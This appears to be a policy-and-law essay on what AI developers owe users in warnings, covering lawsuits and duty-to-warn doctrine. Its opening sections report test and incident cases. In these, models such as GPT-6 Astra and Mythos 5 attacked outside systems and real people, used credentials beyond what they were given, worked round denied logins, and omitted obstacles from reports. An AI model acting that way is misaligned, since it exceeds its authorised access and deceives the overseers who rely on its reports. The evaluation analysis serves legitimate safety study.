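It is also unclear how much Astra's behaviour depended on its suspicion that it was in a simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as fake, the finding is much less alarming. But models do mistake real targets for fake ones. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with live internet access, and in ten runs the agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had wrongly described its real targets as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*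 (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a study of that incident, advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The same doubt applies to reassuring results. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour in its three-day test, but concluded that they were not substantial evidence either way. A warning should therefore give AISI's rate and the conditions under which it was measured, and should not offset that rate with a reassuring score from another test.

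### A warning for the deployer and one for the consumer

A software firm considering Astra in September 2026 could have used something like this:

An adequate warning about GPT-6 Astra would say, before users connect it to live systems, that it may act against unrelated computers and people when a task is difficult or keeps failing. It would report that Astra tried to put harmful code into outside software in 29% of runs in a government simulation. It would explain that the tasks were hard security exercises designed to test for this behaviour, with the developer's cyber safeguards off, and that the developer does not know the rate in ordinary business use. The warning would advise users to block internet access unless the task needs it, and then to allow only the sites it needs. Users should also list what Astra may touch and state that everything else is off limits, which greatly reduces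 the behaviour but does not eliminate it. Astra's requests for permission should go to a person, and the automatic answer must be no if nobody is available. Users should keep passwords for other systems out of Astra's reach and stop any task that fails repeatedly. If Astra enters an outside system, they should stop it, keep the records, and tell the system's owner and the developer at once. The warning would state that it applies to the September 2026 version and that the developer will send a new one if the model or the evidence changes.

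The advice on scope and permission comes directly from AISI's results. OpenAI adds some support from the July incident, in which nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI identified this as a possible cause. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer at the company Secure, gave similar advice on internet access in SecurityBrief UK and recommended watching agents in real time so that staff can stop them. The instruction to stop tasks that are failing is an inference from the design of the scenarios, and AISI did not test it.

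The draft does not suggest asking Astra whether its plan is safe. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they examined often continued an attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. They left Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too readily. Written instructions are not fully reliable either, since Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even after the researchers added a section to its notes telling it not to attack.

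A consumer, like the bookkeeper, doesn't need a percentage. She needs a few lines on the screen where she connects an account:

> **This assistant can act in your accounts and may do more than you asked.** It may use passwords it finds in your email or files. Connect only the accounts it needs for this job. Leave "Ask me first" on for payments and messages. Afterwards, check the account itself as well as the assistant's summary. To stop it, press Stop and disconnect the account.

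In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, an employee asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and, without asking, used it to read messages as that service. Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, though it received serious flags less often overall. In a separate OpenAI test, Astra met barriers such as a denied login while doing office work, and looked for a way round them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the test is closer to the boiler and the bookkeeping model than anything in AISI's report, so a deployer of a household product should give it more weight.

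### Disclaimers, terms and system cards

Existing documents contain parts of an adequate warning. ChatGPT has long carried the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" under its message box. Every user sees it at the right moment, but it only covers information, and checking a fact afterwards does not help someone whose assistant has already turned off the boiler. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, which told users not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth", have the same limit. Usage policies instead regulate customers' conduct. OpenAI's October 2025 version, for example, barred customers from providing tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. That rule does not describe what the model might do on its own.

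Launch material can work against a warning. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI told users that they could trust the model's judgement more than before and hand tasks over to it. In a short, seven-point safety overview published the same day, OpenAI said that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope but did not mention AISI's finding. Transformer, an AI policy publication, contrasted the company's claim to have "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" with the worrying picture in the system card.

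The system card is much better. OpenAI included an early version of AISI's finding, described the conditions, and explained how simulation awareness might weaken the result. But it reported that clearer instructions cut the behaviour from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500, and left deployers to work out for themselves that they should rewrite their own instructions. The passage is also deep in a very long document that OpenAI published only on release day.

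The card's figures also went out of date. It reported 60 of 499, or 12%, while AISI's September report put the rate at 29.2%, after its researchers had made the simulation more realistic. The difference may come partly from how they counted. The card's change log lists six revisions up to 29 September, including a correction to some health scores, but none to AISI's figures. A deployer who checked the card that day would have found less than half the newly published rate. OpenAI has had a place for updates since 2025, when it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub to share test results on an ongoing basis, according to *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* in Tom's Guide. An email would be much better, though, because deployers must remember to visit a web page.

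| Document | Hazard | Frequency and conditions | Recipient | Consequence and precaution | Delivery | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line under the message box | "Mistakes" | None | Every user | Check important information | At the moment of use | Not tied to a model |
| Terms of use | Inaccurate output | None | Account holders | Do not rely on output alone | At sign-up | Dated versions |
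| Usage policies | Forbidden uses | None | Customers | Rules for the customer | Separate web page | Dated versions |
| Astra safety overview | Several, but not AISI's finding | A few figures | General public | No precautions | Release day | Predates AISI's report |
| Astra system card | Specific, including AISI's finding | Detailed, with limits | No particular reader | Consequences, but little advice | Release day, in a very long document | Change log, but AISI's figures remained old |

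New models can also make old advice inadequate. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A consumer who had learned to rely on the assistant's summary would need to know that. A developer could retest each precaution with every release and send a new notice whenever one stops working.

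### Whether people act on warnings

Models' answers used to include many more warnings. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images and searched the answers for disclaimers. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images. Developers see part of this trend as progress, since users find constant caveats annoying. OpenAI lists as one of Astra's improvements that it is less likely to "add excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats".

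Counting disclaimers does not show whether anyone acted on them. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI's expressions of doubt in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. So wording matters, and expressing doubt about a particular answer can help.

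General disclaimers look less useful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks, followed by advice from an AI model. One group saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice, and others saw different aids, such as highlighted uncertain passages. The aids reduced over-reliance, but a user who trusts all advice a little less will also reject some correct answers, and the aids generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the advice.

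Both experiments concern advice that people could weigh before using it. When a model acts by itself, a precaution can work without anyone reading it if the deployer builds it into the product. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplace applications by giving its models a confirmation policy, which told them when to stop and ask the user.

| Unwanted outcomes in OpenAI's workplace test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
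|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented about four in five unauthorised transactions. For Astra, the improvement was much smaller, and data leaks were slightly more frequent with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). Even so, the default setting protects users who skip every notice. The part of the warning addressed to the deployer, who chooses the defaults, therefore probably deserves the most effort.

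### Objections

A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to warn about each one, and nobody at the company could have listed boilers in advance. The developer can instead describe the conditions under which the model fails. The warning "When something blocks a task, the model may use access you did not give it" covers a boiler, a bookkeeping program and most other products that deployers might build. This approach covers only known faults. AISI regards finding new kinds of failure, which earlier models never showed, as an urgent and unsolved problem, according to Help Net Security.

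Users would soon dismiss warnings unread if they appeared too often, even if each were accurate. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, 13.62% of Astra's tasks were flagged for a minor fault, such as overstated confidence. If each fault produced a notice, users would see one in about every seven tasks. About one task in 1,600 was flagged for a serious fault. An app could interrupt the user only before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion, and the deployer could describe minor faults in its documentation.

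A detailed warning might also help attackers, but explaining the precautions rarely requires giving the dangerous details. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations about a newer AISI test, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reproduces the advice, which includes disconnecting systems that do not need internet access and dealing with vulnerabilities within hours. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, added that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

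AISI also disclosed the weaknesses of its test. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A criminal could not learn from this how to carry out the attack. AISI did publish the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run, $168, which might encourage some criminals, but defenders need to know how cheap an attack has become. If even stating the precaution would reveal a weakness, the developer can fix the fault first and give the details confidentially to the authorities.

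The hardest objection is that warnings do little for people who cannot protect themselves. Like the supplier in the bookkeeping example, the maintainers in AISI's simulation were not the model's users, and a general notice would hardly have helped them. If the recipient can do nothing to reduce the danger, the developer has to remove it, restrict access or hold the model back. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. It went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled the planned October release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users accurately what it had done. A warning about the inaccurate reports would have been little use, because many users have no other record of the model's work to check.

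## Lawsuits by users and states over missing warnings

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided, after hearing the evidence, that an AI developer failed to give a warning it owed. Judges have let some of these claims go forward, which is a much smaller step. Nearly everything in the suits about what a chatbot did to a user is still an allegation.

The danger also differs from the one in the household example, where an assistant's action, turning off a boiler, does the harm. Most of these plaintiffs instead blame a chatbot's conversation for a suicide, a delusion or an overdose, and they say nobody warned them about relying on the chatbot or believing it.

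### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the app's founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violation of Florida's deceptive trade practices law, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

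Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, including those for defective design and failure to warn. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective, needed a warning or caused Setzer's death, and the parties settled before anyone did.

Lawyers disagree about how much Conway's ruling decided. Mondaq reports that it remained an open question whether the chatbot was a product. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), Conway did treat it as a product, because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Conway accepted the label to let the design claims continue, and the case settled before anyone tested it against evidence. Her ruling does not bind other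 courts, though plaintiffs can cite it.

The judge's treatment of Google matters for any developer that supplies a model for someone else's product. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had built the app on Google's architecture, using Google's intellectual property and computing infrastructure. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), these allegations were enough to keep Google in the case as a component maker because they described Google's substantial participation in integrating its models into the app.

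### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' case with 11 others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Coordination lets one California judge manage similar suits from different counties. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Murphy paused all 12 cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. The order does not address whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning.

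According to the lawyers who asked for coordination, the plaintiffs in eight of the cases all allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn consumers of the risks. They allege that ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, tendency to flatter and agree, and constant availability together foster psychological dependence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight are wrongful-death claims and two involve minors.

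According to Mondaq, plaintiffs typically accuse AI companies of failing to disclose that chatbots make false statements that sound confident, and that users can grow emotionally reliant on them over long conversations. Parents add that nobody told them about the possible effects on a developing brain. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not mention dependence, so plaintiffs can reasonably argue that it was inadequate, though they still have to prove causation. They also connect the missing warning to the chatbot's design, because a chatbot that sounds caring may hide the risk that users need to know about.

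Some plaintiffs also claim voluntary undertaking. They argue that a company took on a duty to protect users when it set up safety teams and publicly emphasised users' well-being, and that it then performed this duty carelessly. Courts have not accepted general safety commitments as a source of such a broad duty. A specific promise that a parent relied on, such as a promise to block certain conversations with children, would probably be a better basis for the claim.

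Sam Nelson's parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT coached the 19-year-old to take a fatal combination of drugs. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026), they say that ChatGPT at first refused his questions about drugs and warned him of the risks, but began giving him information about doses after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because ChatGPT had already warned him about it. OpenAI replied that the version involved is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

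The parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib complain that they were not alerted to the danger their son was in. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026, and his mother said that ChatGPT "had twenty-three days to warn a mother", according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Such an alert would have told them about their own son, unlike a product warning, which would have told all parents about the risks before their children used ChatGPT. A court could find that OpenAI owed the family a product warning without deciding that it also had to alert them.

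The number of cases has grown quickly. At the time of a July 2026 hearing, there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The Habibs filed in October, alongside two people who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) expect all three cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

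In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and that OpenAI failed to warn him. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit merely because Adams's estate was suing in state court, according to Legal Newsline. He reasoned that what caused her death and what caused his were not necessarily the same question. The two suits may also differ on warnings, since a notice on Soelberg's screen would not have reached his mother.

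In another order, dated 3 December 2026, a federal judge hearing the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting refused to keep most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The order concerns only public access to evidence.

### State suits and consumer deception

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, mostly for consumer deception. Such a case depends on whether the company misled its users, and a state can usually bring one without identifying a particular person whom a warning would have saved.

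| Question | Failure to warn | Consumer deception |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually sues? | An injured user or the family | A state, and in many states consumers too |
| What did the company do wrong? | It gave no adequate warning of a danger | It made a misleading statement or hid an important fact |
| Must someone have been injured? | Yes | Usually not, when the state sues |
| What about causation? | A proper warning would have prevented the injury | The state usually shows that consumers were likely to be misled |
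| Does it matter if a chatbot is a service? | Yes, for strict liability | Usually not, since these laws generally cover services |
| What can the court order? | Damages | Penalties, changes in conduct and sometimes refunds |

Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is the most similar to the families' cases. Mondaq describes the suit's legal theories as product liability and failure to warn, and predicts that other plaintiffs will copy them.

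On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify deception as the main charge. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that a harmful product was safe. Their evidence includes the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app and an allegedly unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count over the testing of autonomous agents, citing the Hugging Face break-in.

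Texas also sued in October. Attorney General Ken Paxton said that OpenAI has a responsibility to "protect users and warn them of the many dangers of its platform", according to The Post Newspaper. He announced claims under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, not a failure-to-warn count, but the two overlap because the act also forbids sellers to withhold information they knew about in order to induce a sale. If Texas could show that OpenAI hid a known danger to win customers, the failure to warn would count as deception under the act.

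A developer that boasts of its model's safety gives states statements to cite in a deception claim. It could reduce that risk by making fewer promises, but saying less would not help against a failure-to-warn claim and might strengthen it. A developer that wants protection from both has to describe the danger accurately. OpenAI could also argue that words such as "trustworthy" are too vague to deceive anyone, a defence lawyers call puffery. That defence would work less well for an age rating, which parents may use to decide whether a child can have the app.

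None of these state suits appears to have produced a ruling on its merits by early December.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability does not apply to services, so OpenAI could defeat some of the families' claims, whatever ChatGPT said, if courts treat ChatGPT as a service. Its filings in the coordinated cases call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported on 21 October that OpenAI took the same position in Florida, where it asked a federal court to dismiss suits over a university shooting. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

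The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over features that OpenAI chose and released to millions of people. A memory feature that works the same way for every customer looks more like part of a product than like a therapist's advice tailored to one patient. *Garcia* gives the plaintiffs some support.

A plaintiff who loses this argument can still sue for negligence. In California's coordinated social media cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in October 2023 that the platforms were not products for the purpose of product liability, but she let negligence claims continue. *Defendants’ Demurrer to Claims for Sex and Age Discrimination* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2024) records that in March 2024 she rejected a count the plaintiffs called "Non-Product Negligent Failure to Warn", though she allowed them to rewrite it. So the product label may matter more to a family whose case rests on a missing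 warning than to one with strong evidence of careless design.

Congress could settle the question by passing the proposed AI LEAD Act, which would classify certain AI systems as products and allow failure-to-warn claims against both developers and deployers. Its passage is uncertain, according to Mondaq.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Social media companies have often used it to defeat claims over their users' posts.

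The Section 230 defence fits a chatbot less well because the model generates the answer. A developer could argue that the answer derives from training text that other people wrote. According to Mondaq, this argument is difficult to sustain when the model produces new sentences rather than reproducing a particular source, and Section 230 has not played a central role in the injury suits against AI companies so far. Altman appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on Section 230 when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023.

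A single answer can mix quoted and generated text, however. A chatbot with web access might quote a dangerous recipe word for word and then add its own encouragement. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that immunity depends on such technical details, and they distinguish systems that only quote sources from those that compose answers. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability for AI companies, and want the law to encourage specific technical improvements in safety.

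A warning claim avoids much of this difficulty. The family alleges that OpenAI itself failed to include a warning, and a missing warning is not information from another person. In the social media cases, courts have similarly distinguished claims over a platform's own design or warnings from claims over what its users posted.

### Chatbot output as speech

The First Amendment may be a stronger defence, because it protects a speaker's own words as well as other people's. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

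There are serious arguments for and against protecting a model's output as speech. A model calculates which words are likely to come next, and nobody may have intended to communicate the resulting message. Yet readers use the text as they would a person's, to learn things and form opinions. If the output had no protection, a state could presumably forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, so the view that it is unprotected is hard to accept without some limit.

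Plaintiffs try to avoid the problem by suing over design. This works well for claims about a memory feature or the lack of a time limit, but less well for claims about flattery. When a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion, the agreement may result from a design choice, but it also has content, so a court that awards damages for it comes close to penalising what the chatbot said.

A failure-to-warn claim also has an advantage under the First Amendment, because a court can require a notice about emotional dependence without forbidding the AI from giving any answer. The First Amendment would still apply, since the law would be compelling the company to speak, but American courts generally accept short factual safety notices more readily than restrictions on speech.

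### The social media trial as a comparison

A California trial against Meta and YouTube is the best available evidence of how these defences work before a jury. The plaintiff, known as K.G.M., blamed the platforms' design for harm she suffered as a minor. Before the trial, Meta argued that Section 230 barred her claims. Judge Kuhl, in her *Minute Order* (2026), referred the company to her earlier 89-page ruling, which had addressed that argument. The jury found both companies liable and awarded millions of dollars.

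On 9 June 2026, the court refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Mondaq quotes its finding of "substantial evidence that plaintiff was harmed by the design features of Instagram", regardless of the content. The court had also repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. It rejected Meta's free-speech defence, which relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects a platform's choices about which posts to show. The California court said *Moody* did not address harm from design features.

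Lawyers suing OpenAI will want the same instructions and the same distinction. But the order comes from a trial court, and Meta has said it expects an appeals court to overturn it. The cases also differ because Instagram mostly displays other people's posts. This difference helps the plaintiffs because it gives Meta a better Section 230 defence than OpenAI has. It also helps OpenAI, because a jury can separate design from content fairly easily for Instagram, but less easily for a chatbot, whose answers are the main thing its developer offers.

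A win for one injured user does not guarantee a win for plaintiffs harmed less directly. In November 2026, a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### Whether the user or an illness caused the harm

Causation is probably the defence that most threatens the families' claims, since it can defeat a claim even if a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product and that OpenAI should have warned its users.

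OpenAI set out this defence in the Raine case on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

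The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that ChatGPT was not simply encouraging Adam, and that he may have ignored a formal warning. But the Raines could answer that the system had detected his distress more than 100 times and continued the conversation, which would support their claim that it should have disengaged and make it harder to call his use unforeseeable. The referrals also went to Adam, so they do not rebut the complaint that nobody warned his parents.

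A history of mental illness does not automatically defeat a claim either. If a chatbot can worsen suicidal thoughts, people who already have them most need the warning. The families would still need experts to separate ChatGPT's contribution from everything else in a person's life. The Habibs have tried to address this in advance by alleging that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

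The type of injury can also limit a case. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because state product liability law required a physical injury, according to Mondaq. A user who suffered a chatbot-induced delusion but no physical harm might lose in New York for the same reason. The coordinated cases are in California, so the New York ruling does not control them.

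### California's bar on blaming the AI's autonomy

Under a California statute known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore cannot argue that it is not liable because its model acted on its own in ways nobody programmed.

The Nelsons' lawyers rely on AB 316. CNA quotes them as saying that a company is liable for harm its product causes "no matter how clever, independent, willful, spiteful" the product may be. That goes further than the statute, which does not make a developer automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the claim, and the developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another person shares the fault. OpenAI can therefore still use its defence in the Raine case,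 which blames Adam's use of ChatGPT and his earlier condition, not the model's independence.

The law would have a clearer effect in the household case. The developer could not tell a California jury that the assistant had decided by itself to use the installer's password, but it could argue that the deployer should never have connected the assistant to the family's email. OpenAI may argue that the statute does not apply to Nelson's death, because he died in May 2025, before it took effect.

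### How mock jurors divide the fault

Jurors might blame the AI even if lawyers cannot. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 with 199 Americans recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each participant judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The researchers excluded some of the 398 sets of answers because the participant had failed an attention check.

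The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case.

When the AI was no longer an option for assigning fault, its share usually did not all go to the company that had put the system into use. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of its share moved to the victim, the user or both.

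Some of this shift is rescaling. If everyone's share grows in proportion when the AI drops out, the victim and the user get a little more fault even though the juror's view of them hasn't changed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted only the shifts that went beyond rescaling, and found them in 26 of 95 answers (27%). One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss would be entitled to $75,000 under the second division, compared with $90,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's share.

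The weight-loss case comes closest to a dispute over warnings. A user asked an AI for a diet plan and passed it to a friend with kidney problems, who was harmed. One participant pointed out that the AI had recommended seeing a doctor, and at first put all the blame on the friend for ignoring that advice. On average, participants gave the friend 64% of the fault after the AI was removed, although the researchers had written the case to suggest about 50%. This hints that jurors can be hard on people who disregard a warning. But the warning may not have caused the higher figure. The researchers did not test a version without one, and they had designed the case so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

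In a third round, the researchers explained different rules for converting fault into money. Under some rules, a small change in the percentage of fault has a large effect, such as denying the victim any compensation. Participants rarely adjusted their answers to get round such a rule. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among people who had not learned about it.

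The participants read a paragraph and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and argue with one another. The study also treats the deployer and the developer as one party, so it cannot be used to predict how a jury would divide fault between OpenAI and a firm that built a product on its model. But it identifies a problem that AB 316 may not solve. The statute stops a company from blaming the AI, but a juror who privately blames the AI may still assign part of the AI's fault to the victim.

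Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable, which would let a victim collect the whole award from the company if the user could not pay. This would not have helped in the 23 answers where the fault moved only to the victim. It would also do little for families like the Raines, because the user was the person who died, and any fault the jury assigned to him would reduce what his parents could recover.

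## Whether a developer must warn the police or a likely victim

American law generally does not require anyone to stop another person from committing a crime or to warn the victim. If a man overhears a stranger in a bar planning a murder and tells nobody, the victim's family can't sue him. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships, such as the one between a jailer and a prisoner. The families of people shot at Tumbler Ridge want a court to apply such an exception to OpenAI, which closed the future shooter's account without telling the police.

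### The exception for psychotherapists

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

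Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that the therapists had a duty to warn her. The court reheard the case and, in 1976, replaced that duty with a broader one to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might mean warning her, calling the police or taking some other step. The court was deciding only whether the parents had a valid claim, so it did not decide whether the therapists had been careless.

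The duty depended on a special relationship between therapist and patient, a serious danger of violence, and a victim the therapists could identify. The campus police also knew about the danger, but the court held that they owed Tarasoff no such duty because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found that a county had no duty to warn of a threat that did not identify a particular child. The county had released a teenager who had threatened to kill some young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. A California statute now makes a psychotherapist liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states have their own versions, and some only permit a therapist to warn.

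### From the closed account to the lawsuits

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. One of the later lawsuits says it was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Mother Jones reported, without disclosing its sources, that she had asked about mass killings at a famous real shopping mall, according to CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026).

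OpenAI's staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed it but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

According to Infobae, the plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account did find a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Complaints filed on 2 September 2026 also allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. In the reply NPR quotes, Kwon does not say whether the reviewers recommended contacting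 the authorities, and no court has decided what happened.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. Five days later, the FBI told Canadian investigators that OpenAI had found two accounts, according to CityNews' *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026).

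O'Leary's letter of 26 February also described looser criteria. OpenAI could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and under these criteria it would have referred the account it closed in June. The letter dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which may mean before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed. In March, the minister, Evan Solomon, asked for something similar when he called on OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

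Seven families sued in April. Another 30 people who were at the school sued in September, as did British Columbia and the local school district. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national police force.

### Whether OpenAI was in a therapist's position

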